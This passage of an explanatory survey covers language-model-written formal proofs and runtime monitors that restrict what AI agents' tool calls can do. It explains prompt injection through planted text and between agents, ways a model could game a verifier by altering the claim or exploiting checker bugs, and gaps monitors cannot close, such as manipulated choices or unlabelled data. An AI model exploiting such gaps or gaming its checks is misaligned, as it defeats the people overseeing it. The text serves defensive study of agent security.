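i := 0;  q := 0;  d := 1;
while i < n do
    q := q + d;
    d := d + 2;
    i := i + 1
{ q = n² }
```

A model might first propose the invariant "q = i² and i ≤ n". This is true on every pass, but the verifier rejects it because it doesn't constrain d. If i = 0, q = 0 and d = 7, the invariant holds before a pass, but afterwards q is 7 when it should be 1. The verifier reports that the loop may not preserve q = i², which suggests that the proof needs a fact about d.

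Suppose the model adds d = i + 1. That holds at the start, but each pass raises d by 2 and i by only 1, so the verifier rejects this too. On its third attempt, the model tries d = 2i + 1. The new q is i² + 2i + 1 = (i+1)² and the new d is 2i + 3 = 2(i+1) + 1, so the verifier accepts.

The two wrong guesses wasted some time but did no other harm. A sound verifier never accepts a false claim, whatever proposals it receives, so the model's skill affects only whether and how soon it finds a proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models because the checker rejects any nonsense the model makes up, and the model has to try again.

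The argument fails if the model can change the claim being proved or bypass the checker, so developers lock the specification in advance and scan each submission for placeholders, added axioms and similar tricks. An agent that makes thousands of attempts might also find a bug in the checker by chance, like the one in Lean's kernel.

If the program is wrong, no proof exists and the model could keep trying forever, so a good agent also looks for an input on which the program fails. Many of the bugs that verification uncovers are found when someone investigates why a proof is stuck.

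### Proving old code and writing new code

When a model verifies existing code, it is given the program and the specification and writes only the proof. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses "vericoding" for a different task, in which the model is given only the specification and writes both the program and the proof.

Vericoding can be easier than proving existing code correct because the model can choose an algorithm that is simple to prove and change it if the proof fails. Existing code may rely on clever tricks that are hard to prove correct, or contain a bug that makes a proof impossible until someone fixes it.

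The same freedom can lead to useless programs if the specification, like the one for sorting, does not limit running time. One task from Bursuc and colleagues is to add two binary numbers. A program that counts up from zero to the answer satisfies the specification, but for numbers with 100 binary digits it would take longer than the age of the universe.

Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library written entirely by language models. Its developers specify each algorithm in Lean and model the instructions of six kinds of processor. The code is in assembly language, which can be very fast but is hard for people to review. Lean proofs show that the code computes the specified function and that its running time does not reveal secret data. The assembly can therefore be as complicated as speed requires, because nobody has to read it to know that it is correct.

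### From short functions to parts of real systems

Early benchmarks tested whether models could complete proofs of short programs. DafnyBench, for example, contains 782 existing Dafny programs, and the model has to supply their missing assertions and invariants. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes dafny-annotator, which does this by combining a language model with a search over possible annotations. The best success rate on such tasks was 68 per cent, but Bursuc and colleagues report that it had reached 96 per cent a year later.

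A benchmark from September 2025 has 12,504 specifications, of which 10,868 passed quality checks. Models usually had five attempts at each task. They filled in blanks in a fixed file, and the researchers checked the answers for known ways of bypassing the verifier. The success rates were 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. Adding an English description of the task made no significant difference.

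Dafny's advantage comes partly from its solver, but the tasks also differ. About 4,000 of the 6,368 usable Lean tasks come from a collection that has no counterpart in the other two languages. In these tasks, several functions have to work together. One task is to write the operations that insert and remove elements in a heap, a data structure for finding the smallest element quickly, and to prove that removing all the elements one by one produces a sorted list. Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a sample of the translated specifications and found a few that trivial programs could satisfy.

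Real systems need different proofs from these exercises. In 2024 and 2025, researchers using the model GPT-4o proved 90 per cent of 150 small Verus programs, but at most 20 per cent of the tasks from three larger systems. Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025), in *VeruSAGE*, therefore collected 849 tasks from eight systems written in Rust, including operating systems, a memory allocator and storage software. Each task is to prove one function. The averages per task differ greatly from those of the small programs:

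| | Small Verus programs | VeruSAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Total lines | 32 | 947 |
| Lines of specification | 8 | 496 |
| Lines of proof | 10 | 50 |
| Loops | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| Auxiliary lemmas | 0.07 | 2.4 |

Most of these tasks contain no loop, so writing loop invariants is a small part of the work. The model has to interpret hundreds of lines of specification, often a description of the whole system's state, and find the lemmas that connect them. The few loops can still be very demanding, and one in an operating system needed 149 lines of invariants.

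The best agent proved more than 80 per cent of the tasks, taking an average of 7.2 minutes on each. Yang and colleagues compared two agent designs. One gave the model detailed proof strategies and controlled the order of its work, which greatly helped the small model o4-mini. The other gave a general coding agent a short prompt, the verifier, the verifier's standard library and a program that detects cheating. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 did better with this simpler design.

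Memorized proofs cannot explain the whole result. The code of Atmosphere, one of the operating systems, did not become public until November 2025, after these models were trained, yet the best agent proved 83 per cent of the 157 Atmosphere tasks. Models also proved 33 more that human experts had not yet finished.

### Composing the proofs

A language model can have a high success rate at proving single functions correct and still leave the system unverified. If it succeeds on 80 per cent of a system's 1,000 functions, 200 remain unproved, and any theorem about the whole system has to assume that those 200 behave as specified.

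VeruSAGE also leaves out some of the hardest work, because human experts had already chosen function contracts (preconditions and postconditions) that fit together. When the function in a task calls another one, the agent gets only the other function's contract and may assume that it holds. Verus works the same way, and the method is sound as long as somebody eventually proves every contract.

Proofs can fail to combine even when every function is correct. Suppose a function returns the largest number in a non-empty list, but its postcondition guarantees only that no element exceeds the result. The function passes verification. A second function calls the first, searches the list for the result and deletes that element. The proof of the second function fails because the postcondition also allows a number larger than every element, which the search would not find. Somebody has to strengthen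 the postcondition and prove the first function again. If the repair had been a new precondition, every other caller would have to establish it, and some of their proofs might fail.

In 2026, the computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs, according to slides from Lean (2026). A borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse references to data. The Lean development has 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, but a human still had to devise new proof strategies, and reasoning across function calls took two days. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert in formal methods likewise found that Claude Code could complete many complex steps alone but needed a "project manager"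 for the whole proof.

By November 2026, agents were writing much larger proofs. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the reference implementation of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. One agent wrote the specifications with a person's guidance, and a team of other agents then wrote the proofs without supervision. Lean's kernel had to check each proof against the approved specification. The theorems connect the security of the protocol to the unmodified machine code. One establishes forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages.

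The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor model. Someone has to read those 26,000 lines, though not the proofs, and they are about three times as long as seL4's C code.

### Why verify machine code?

Chaudhuri and colleagues worked on machine code because a proof about source code needs a formal model of the programming language, and a language model may model the program inaccurately. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database etcd implements Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent. Claude returned essentially the description from the appendix of the original Raft paper. The description passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

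A machine-code proof starts from the bytes that the processor executes. To represent the program, it needs only a model of what each instruction does, which is the same for every program. As with seL4's binary proof, the compiler is no longer part of the trusted base. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that this is an improvement but points out that the models of the processor and of Linux are still large and need checking themselves.

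### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

The largest test of this approach so far started from fuzzing, a common way to look for security bugs. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service fuzzes open-source libraries using short test programs, or entry points, written for each library. Each entry point takes a string of bytes and passes it to some of the library's functions.

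Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents joint work with the startup Theorem that turned such tests into theorems. A fuzz test checks that a program behaves properly on one input at a time. The corresponding theorem is

for every byte string b of less than 64 MB, the program exits normally when run on b.

A normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error (such as writing past the end of an array) and no failed assertion. The existing tests therefore supplied the specifications, so nobody had to work out what each library was for. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. In a few weeks, the project proved such theorems for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, with about 180 million lines of Rocq in total.

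The number of inputs each theorem covers has more than 150 million digits. If a program crashes only when eight specific bytes each have a specific value, purely random inputs would trigger the crash about once in 1.8 × 10^19 tries. Real fuzzers do better because they keep and alter inputs that reach new parts of the code, but they can still miss such bugs.

The project also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude wrote patches for them. One bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. If a program needed a patch, the theorem holds for the patched version, so users are protected only once they install it. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, the specifications of programs it could not prove, and the trusted components, so that others can check the work.

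The theorems have narrow conditions:

- They cover the code that an entry point can reach, not the whole library. An application that calls other functions, or calls the same ones in a different order, may still crash.
- They concern programs compiled for RISC-V processors, whereas most phones and servers use other kinds. If the C code does something that the language leaves undefined, one compiler may turn it into harmless instructions and another into harmful ones.
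- They assume a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a particular model of how Linux behaves. They therefore do not rule out errors that occur when two threads change the same data, or when the hardware malfunctions.

### Where 630,000 lines of proof go

cJSON is a small library that reads JSON, a text format for exchanging data. Proving that it cannot crash took about 630,000 lines of Rocq for 391 lines of C, or about 1,600 lines of proof per line of code. The seL4 proof needed 23, although it established the much stronger property that the code does what its specification says.

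Machine code accounts for much of the difference. A C statement that attaches a new item to a list becomes several instructions that load addresses into registers and write to memory. The proof has to show that each write goes to an address that belongs to the program and changes nothing else. Machine code also lacks variable names and types, so the proof has to establish that the bytes the C code treats as a list do form one, that each link points to the next item, and that no two items overlap.

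The project verified static binaries, which include a copy of every library function they use, so the proof also has to cover code outside cJSON, such as memory allocation functions. A typical binary in the study had about 18,000 instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction.

A JSON list can contain other lists, so the parser calls itself, and each call uses some of a limited area of memory called the stack. The proof has to show that no input, however deeply nested, can exhaust the stack. It also has to cover cases where a request for memory fails halfway through building a list, which tests rarely reach.

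A human team would probably have looked for a shorter proof, because people have to write and maintain every line. A language model can repeat a similar argument thousands of times, and the kernel checks the result however long it is. The length still matters when the code changes. Even a new compiler version can produce different instructions, and the proof must then be repaired or regenerated.

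### Crash-free software can still be wrong

A JSON parser that returned an empty list for every input would never crash and would satisfy the theorem about cJSON. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers the bugs that such theorems miss, in which software breaks implicit rules about how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. In a comparison of four ways to find them with language models, the simplest methods worked best.

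Proving more than the absence of crashes requires a specification of what the program should do. For some programs, a public standard can serve as that specification. In the same project with Theorem, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the document that defines it.

Python had no such document to prove against, because in practice its standard implementation, CPython, determines what a program does. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the language in Rust, and Verus proved that it matched a formal description of CPython's behaviour. To check that description, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed for 99.95 per cent of them, and the team attributed the differences to known edge cases. The proof therefore covers every program in the chosen part of Python, but the evidence that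 the formal description matches CPython comes from testing.

### What machine-written proofs cost

Experts' salaries used to make up most of the cost of a proof. Kleppmann calculates that verifying seL4 took half a person-day per line of code, and he guesses that a few hundred people worldwide could write such proofs. Language models shift much of that cost to computing time, which is cheaper and easier to buy more of.

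Theorem's *lf-lean* describes translating all 1,276 statements in a Rocq textbook into Lean and proving the translations correct. Models completed this work for 97 per cent of the statements alone. People solved six very hard ones in about two days, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that the whole task would have taken people about two years and nine months.

The two days cover only the six hard statements, not the computing or the work of building the system. The task also suits machines unusually well, because the Rocq text determines exactly what each Lean translation has to mean. Theorem could therefore generate the specifications automatically, whereas most software has no such original to copy.

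Theorem concludes that verification can grow without extra human oversight for each new project. According to VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship*, the company claims that work that once took experts years can take weeks or even days. These are forecasts from a company that sells verification. The study with Anthropic supports them for crash-freedom, where existing tests supplied the specifications, but doesn't show that the same speed is possible when people must decide what the software should do.

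### Will ordinary software be verified?

Kleppmann's economic argument is that most developers have been right not to verify their software, because for most systems the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of proving their absence. Users also bear much of the cost of bugs, which gives developers less reason to prevent them. Put as a formula, verification is worth paying for when

cost of specification + cost of proof + cost of upkeep < expected loss from the bugs it prevents.

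Language models make proofs easier to produce. Kleppmann argues that they also make proofs more necessary, because they write more code than people can review. He would prefer AI-written code with a proof to code written by hand. He expects verification to become mainstream and thinks habits will soon be a bigger obstacle than technology. The hard part will then be choosing the right specification, but he considers this much quicker than writing a proof by hand.

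Keles doubts that much everyday software has a correct specification. He compares a database to a car's engine, which engineers can describe precisely, and a user interface to the seat, for which there are guidelines, customer wishes and taste, but no formula. The closer software is to its users, the harder it is to define correctness. Such software also changes often. If a shop redesigns its checkout page every month, somebody has to revise the specification each time, and no proof can show that customers will understand the new page.

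This objection is convincing against verifying whole applications, but parts of the checkout page have stable rules. The total must equal the sum of the prices, tax and delivery, one customer must not see another's address, and no input should crash the server. These rules can survive many redesigns. Breaking them also causes the most harmful failures, so proving that the code follows them may be worthwhile even if the rest of the page is only tested.

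The best early candidates for verification are libraries with public standards and many users, such as those for cryptography, compression and reading files. Their specifications change slowly, and every application that uses them benefits from the same proof. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used code of fewer than 200,000 lines, and planning from the beginning how people will adopt the verified version. Without such a plan, users may keep the old version.

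Formalizing software can help find bugs even without a complete proof. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize part of the company's own software and obtained 16 proposed fixes from a couple of short prompts. Developers could check each bug against the real code even if the formal model was inaccurate in places, but they could not have concluded from these results that the software was correct.

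Making proofs easier to produce also makes it harder to know what "formally verified" means. When a proof took years, experts reviewed it closely and the people who wrote it had reputations to protect. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of supposedly verified software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than reviewers can examine. He wants developers to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties they proved and what the proof assumes.

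## Enforcing formal rules on what an AI agent does

Developers increasingly use language models as agents, which act by calling tools such as an email client, a database or a payment system. Nobody can prove that a model will choose its calls well. But its calls take effect only through the software that carries them out, and developers can restrict and verify that software like any other program.

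The usual design puts a runtime monitor between the model and its tools. This program checks each action of the running system against a formal rule and blocks those that break it. When the model proposes a call, such as a refund of 80 euros for order 17, the monitor applies the rule to the call's name, its arguments and the history of earlier calls, then allows the call, refuses it or sends it to a person. The proofs concern the rule and the monitor, so they hold whatever calls the model proposes.

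The main threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Amazon Web Services' *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that language models do not reliably distinguish commands from data, and recommends treating the model as an untrusted actor. The model may ignore a warning in its instructions, but a monitor that only evaluates a formula does not follow instructions in an attacker's text.

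### A refund rule

Suppose a shop gives its customer-service agent the rule "refund at most the order total, once per order, after an identity check". Let refund(o, a) be a call that refunds the amount a for order o. The monitor allows this call at step t if and only if

```
0 < a ≤ total(o)
and  owner(o) passed an identity check at some step s < t
and  no step s < t refunded order o
```

The total and the owner come from the shop's order database, not from the model. The English rule doesn't specify whose identity the agent must check, but the formula has to, and here it specifies the order's owner.

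The monitor doesn't need to store the whole history. It only needs the set V of customers who have passed an identity check and the set R of refunded orders. In this trace, order 17 belongs to Ana and cost 80 euros:

| Step | Proposed call | V before | R before | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refund(17, 80) | empty | empty | Refuse: no identity check |
| 2 | check_identity(Ana) | empty | empty | Allow: Ana passes and joins V |
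| 3 | refund(17, 80) | Ana | empty | Allow: 17 joins R |
| 4 | refund(17, 80) | Ana | 17 | Refuse: second refund |

The agent proposes the same refund three times, and the monitor's verdict depends on what happened before each proposal. A monitor that checked each call in isolation would have to return the same verdict every time. The shop could also have the monitor send the call at step 4 to an employee, in case the first payment never arrived.

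An invariant shows that the monitor works: the money refunded for each order never exceeds its total, and is zero for every order outside R. This holds at the start, when the agent has refunded nothing. Only an allowed refund can change the amounts refunded. The monitor allows refund(o, a) only if o is not in R, so nothing has yet been refunded for o, and the new sum is a, which is at most total(o). By induction, the invariant holds after every step, whatever calls the model proposes.

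The theorem assumes that every refund passes through the monitor and that the database is correct. It also assumes that the monitor allows a refund and adds the order to R in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests for the same order could both succeed, as with the two cash machines. Finally, R has to outlast the conversation. AWS's *Temporal policies*, the documentation for a product that enforces such rules, states that the history covers a single session. That is enough to enforce "after an identity check", but to enforce "once per order" the shop should record refunds in its order database.

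### Schneider's theorem

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) determines which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is observe a system's steps and halt the system before a forbidden one. Such a monitor sees only the run so far. It has no information about what the system will do later, or what it would have done in other circumstances. An enforceable rule must therefore meet three conditions:

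- It judges each run separately, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- If it rejects a partial run, it rejects every continuation of that run. The system might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot wait to see whether later steps make up for a fault.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after finitely many steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. A monitor would never be right to halt an agent for violating a liveness property, because the agent could still do the good thing later, however long it has delayed. Halting it would also guarantee that the good thing never happens.

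In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can stop the provider from doing anything except serving that customer, but it cannot make the provider act. The refund rule has the same limit, because an agent that never refunds anyone obeys it.

A monitor that can only halt the agent can therefore enforce "never email the customer list" but not "finish the task well". The second is a liveness property, and nobody has a formal definition of "well". Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, since "answer within an hour" fails at a definite moment. But the monitor still can't enforce the deadline by halting the agent, because a halted agent won't answer in time. A monitor that can also act could do more, for example by passing the conversation to a person after 50 minutes.

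A monitor can enforce "never send this data" if the rule means that the agent must not send any message after opening a certain file, which is a safety property. It can't enforce the broader rule that nobody may learn anything about the file's contents, because whether a message reveals something depends on what the agent would have written if the file had been different. For example, if the agent refuses credit only to customers whose file shows a debt, a refusal reveals the debt without copying a word from the file. Monitors avoid this problem by enforcing a stricter rule, such as the ban on all messages after the agent opens the file, which also blocks harmless messages.

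### Rule languages for agents

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a proposed bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action or have a language model re-examine the plan. In the last case, the outcome again depends on a model, so no proof can cover it.

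In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write rules for each task, because writing them by hand would take too much work. For a request to summarize unread emails, the policy might allow the agent to read emails but not to send any. Progent blocks every call that no rule allows. As the agent learns more about the task, the model proposes new versions of the policy, which is risky because an attacker's text may have influenced the proposal. An SMT solver therefore searches for a call that the new policy allows but the current one blocks. If none exists, the new policy takes effect immediately. Otherwise, it needs approval. Shi and colleagues prove that the set of allowed calls can never grow without approval, even if an attacker fully controls the model's proposals.

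Amazon enforces rules on agents with its policy language Cedar, in which each rule either permits or forbids an action. AWS gives the example of a policy that lets a refund agent process only refunds below 500 dollars. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a "forbid" overrides every "permit". According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway outside the agent's code checks each tool request against such policies. Amazon also analyzes the policies themselves with automated reasoning. In June 2025 it released a compiler, verified in Lean, that translates Cedar policies into logical formulas for analysis, according to *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026).

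Standard Cedar evaluates only the current request, so it can limit the amount of a refund but can't require an earlier identity check. Amazon's temporal policies add conditions on earlier events, including counts and running totals. In AWS's example, an agent may sell shares only if a matching approval arrived within the previous hour. These policies use Dogwood, an extension of Cedar. Dogwood's public interpreter is not meant for production use, according to its repository. Other researchers build history into the rules in different ways. *VIGIL* (2026), for instance, turns each decision into a single query to an SMT solver.

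### Tracking where data came from

A rule that checks only a tool call's arguments cannot distinguish an email address the user typed from one an attacker planted in a document. CaMeL, a 2025 design that tracks this difference, has three parts, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the plan, records where each value came from, and checks security policies before every tool call.

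For the request "send Ben a summary of the meeting notes", the plan might be:

```
notes   = find_file("meeting notes")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize this", notes)
send_email("Ben", summary)
```

The privileged model writes these lines before anyone opens the notes. If the notes contain an instruction to email someone else, the quarantined model may produce a strange summary, but the plan still contains only one email, and it goes to Ben. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the user's request and other trusted information determine which sequences of tool calls are possible. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the plan runs and what the summary contains. Security policies can restrict the contents, for example by blocking an email based on private data that the recipient is not allowed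 to read.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the guarantee can fail when agents call other agents, even if they all use CaMeL. Text from an untrusted source can lose its label when one agent includes it in a request to another, and the receiving agent treats the request as coming from its user. Their solution sends instructions and data through separate channels and rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Schneider's monitors are easier to combine, since running several on the same system enforces all their rules.

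Coding agents pose another problem because they run shell commands, and a command's text may not reveal what it will do. A command that starts a Python script, for example, could read any file or contact any website. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records its requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. If the policy allows everything the command did, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise, it discards both.

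Tether gives every file a label, such as Public or Sensitive, and updates the labels as data moves. Suppose an agent uploads a public report, copies a sensitive inventory over the report and tries to upload the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but the copy has changed the report's label to Sensitive, so Tether blocks the second upload. The Sensitive label would also carry through any number of further copies. Tether cannot track data inside a running script, so it treats anything a script writes as possibly containing anything the script has read. This avoids missed leaks but causes some false alarms.

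Tether's developers wrote its policy language in Lean, so users can prove that a policy maintains an invariant, such as no network access after the agent has read a sensitive file. Sistla and colleagues also proved general facts about the language, for example that the order of the rules doesn't matter. These proofs start from the list of actions that Tether infers from the recorded requests. The inference has only been fuzz tested, and it is part of the trusted base, along with the operating system, the network proxy and Lean's compiler.

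### Verified policy code

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the policy as a Python function with preconditions and postconditions. The system asks the user about ambiguities, tests the function, and then uses the verifier Nagini to try to prove that it meets these conditions, with the usual rounds of repair when a check fails.

The proof covers the function but not the values it receives. While the agent runs, another language model extracts the function's arguments from the agent's text. If it extracts 8 euros when the agent proposed a refund of 80, the verified function gives the correct answer for a refund of 8. Miculicich and colleagues also caution that a model writes the formal conditions, so the user has to check that they match the request.

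### Measured security and usefulness

Two of the main benchmarks are AgentDojo, which plants instructions in the data for everyday tasks such as banking and email, and the Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent. Most of the figures below come from each system's own developers.

| System | Test | Successful attacks, without and with the system | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
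| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | Task success roughly unchanged |
| Progent | ASB | 70.3% → 3.9% | Task success roughly unchanged |
| VeriGuard, with Claude Sonnet 4 | ASB | 49.9% → 0.0% | Tasks completed under attack: 89.0% → 85.1% |
| CaMeL in every agent | Multi-agent AgentDojo | 12.9% → 0.2% | 21.6 percentage points fewer tasks completed on another benchmark |
| Tether | Two benchmarks for coding agents | All attacks blocked in runs it could fully trace | 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs blocked |
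| AgentSpec | Risky code | Over 90% of unsafe runs prevented | Delays of milliseconds |

The results in the table cannot be used to rank the systems because the tests used different models. In the multi-agent test, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, and almost all of the improvement with CaMeL came from the older GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak for newer models. They also ran CaMeL without security policies, so the result reflects only its control over the sequence of calls.

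CaMeL makes agents much less useful, but the loss shrinks to 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing that output. The researchers had to add descriptions of each tool's output format to get reasonable results.

Progent's headline figures come from tests in which the system automatically approved every expansion of the policy, so they measure how good the model-written policies were and provide little evidence about its theorem. The initial policy alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5 per cent. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. About 6 per cent of updates needed approval, which is few enough for a person to handle on many tasks.

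VeriGuard's reduction of successful attacks to zero is also weak evidence for formal verification. Asking a language model whether each action complied with the policy also stopped every attack, although with Claude Sonnet 4 the agent then completed only 68.3 per cent of its tasks. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks reached zero before they added the verifier. The proof rules out errors that the benchmark may not contain, so these scores may not reflect its value.

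How a monitor responds to a violation matters as much as how well it detects one. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ending the task at the first violation stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. Telling the agent about the violation and letting it replan raised task completion to 62.1 per cent, but 11.9 per cent of attacks succeeded. Also blocking the offending tool call stopped every attack, and the agent completed 63.3 per cent of its tasks.

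Tether's perfect score excludes attacks that involve systems Tether cannot trace, such as databases and background services, although Tether can block all contact with them. The score also excludes attacks that break no data-flow rule, such as those that differ from legitimate work only in their purpose. Sistla and colleagues argue that no formal monitor can stop these without also blocking useful work.

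### Turning instructions into policies

Most organizations already have plain-language rules for their staff. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translates these rules, the agent's instructions and the descriptions of its tools into Cedar. A program first turns the tool descriptions into a schema, which lists the actions and data that a policy may refer to. Then, much as in the pipelines for translating theorems, a language model drafts the rules and revises them using feedback from another model and from Cedar's tools, which check for invalid names, contradictions and rules that can never apply.

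Mondl and colleagues tested this on an agent that works with medical records, using a policy of 88 rules. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of these by hand, and the automatic translation covered more. The resulting policies blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record during ordinary, harmless tasks. The rules that blocked changes most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation first. Because the researchers replayed recorded runs, the agent had no chance to comply after being blocked. They did not measure how many tasks the agent could still complete, so the results do not show whether the policies were thorough or just obstructive. They acknowledge that developers tend to switch off protections that interfere too often.

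Comparing a translation with a correct policy is more informative. *AutoCedar* (2026) fixes a formal target, based on material that people have reviewed, before a model writes any policy. When a policy misses the target, the model receives a concrete request on which the two disagree. In 200 cases with a known correct policy, AutoCedar's policy was equivalent to it in 89.0 per cent, compared with 66.0 per cent when the same model wrote the policy directly. On requests based on real requirements documents from three fields, AutoCedar could express 85.4 per cent and decided 99.3 per cent of those correctly. That is about 85 per cent of all requests, compared with about 35 per cent for direct generation.

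Model-written rules can also miss dangers that nobody spelled out. When OpenAI's o1 wrote AgentSpec rules for household robots, Wang and colleagues found that about 96 per cent of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29 per cent of the hazardous actions. For enforcement, missing a hazardous action is a more serious error than flagging a safe one, so Acar and Goldweber look for a formula at least as strict as the intended rule.

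Translating the refund rule would raise similar questions, such as whether the order total includes delivery and whether an identity check from last month counts. "Once per order" would also prevent a customer who returned one shirt in May from getting a refund for another in June. The monitor would enforce that reading without exception, whereas an employee would probably notice that something was wrong.

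### Where the guarantee stops

A series of permitted actions can still do harm. Suppose the agent misreads a message about a faulty product and refunds 500 customers overnight. The monitor allows every refund if each one is within the order total, is the first for its order and follows an identity check. A limit on total refunds per day would have stopped this, but someone has to think of it in advance. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses an existing monitor for temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events, to look for harmful sequences of individually ordinary calls. That monitor can detect only the sequences that a rule describes.

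Some attacks use only the permissions that a task needs. Shi and colleagues give the example of text that tricks an agent into favouring the attacker's product over other valid choices. A shopping agent has to be able to buy any of these products, so no restriction on its tools can distinguish a manipulated choice from an unmanipulated one.

Rules about data also depend on correct labels. If nobody marks a salary file as sensitive, the agent can upload it without contradicting any theorem about sensitive files. Labelling everything as sensitive would prevent this, but the agent could then send almost nothing.

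A monitor can't control actions that bypass it. Schneider notes that a rule against sending messages works only if the definition of "send" includes every way to send one, some of which may be hidden deep in the system. Progent can run as a separate program between an agent and its external tools. This requires no changes to the agent, but it doesn't cover tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those tools too by adding Progent to the agent's code.

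Most of these monitors also don't check what the agent writes to the user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists this among Progent's main limitations. The refund agent could obey its rule and still tell a customer that the return deadline has passed when it hasn't. Amazon sells a separate product for this problem called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a model's answers with logical rules derived from a company's documents.

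## Guarantees that depend on a model of the world

A monitor can enforce the refund rule because a refund is a definite event in a computer system. Many of the harms people fear from AI, such as a blackout, a car crash or an epidemic, happen outside the computer. To prove that an AI system won't cause one, a verifier needs a formal model of the environment in which the system acts, called a world model, to derive the consequences of each action.

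Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed building advanced AI around such proofs. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its environment, including what is uncertain.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
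- The verifier provides checkable evidence that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

The AI can remain a black box. It might propose a controller for a power grid and a certificate that bounds the risk of harm, and operators would install the controller only if a small, trusted program accepted the certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a readable world model may be easier to obtain than a readable AI, much as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for winning.

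Their idea of a guarantee is broader than a proof that nothing can go wrong. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and count the top three levels as strong. Level 8 is a search for failures with a formula for how much of the space of possibilities remains unsearched. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 is the same bound with a proof short enough for people to read.

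Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives an example of a safety specification. In words, it is

P(someone is harmed if the AI acts, but would not be if it did nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

Both cases use the same values for everything unknown, such as the weather. If a storm would have cut off a hospital's power anyway, the harm doesn't count against the AI. A controller that does nothing satisfies the specification. The limit applies to each deployment separately, so across 10,000 deployments it would still allow an average of almost one in which the AI harms somebody.

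The formula also does not define "harmed." Defining harm from a chatbot's advice is difficult because text lacks a specification, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a robust definition would need a very detailed world model. They suggest starting with easier cases, such as computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials.

### Provable safety as the only path

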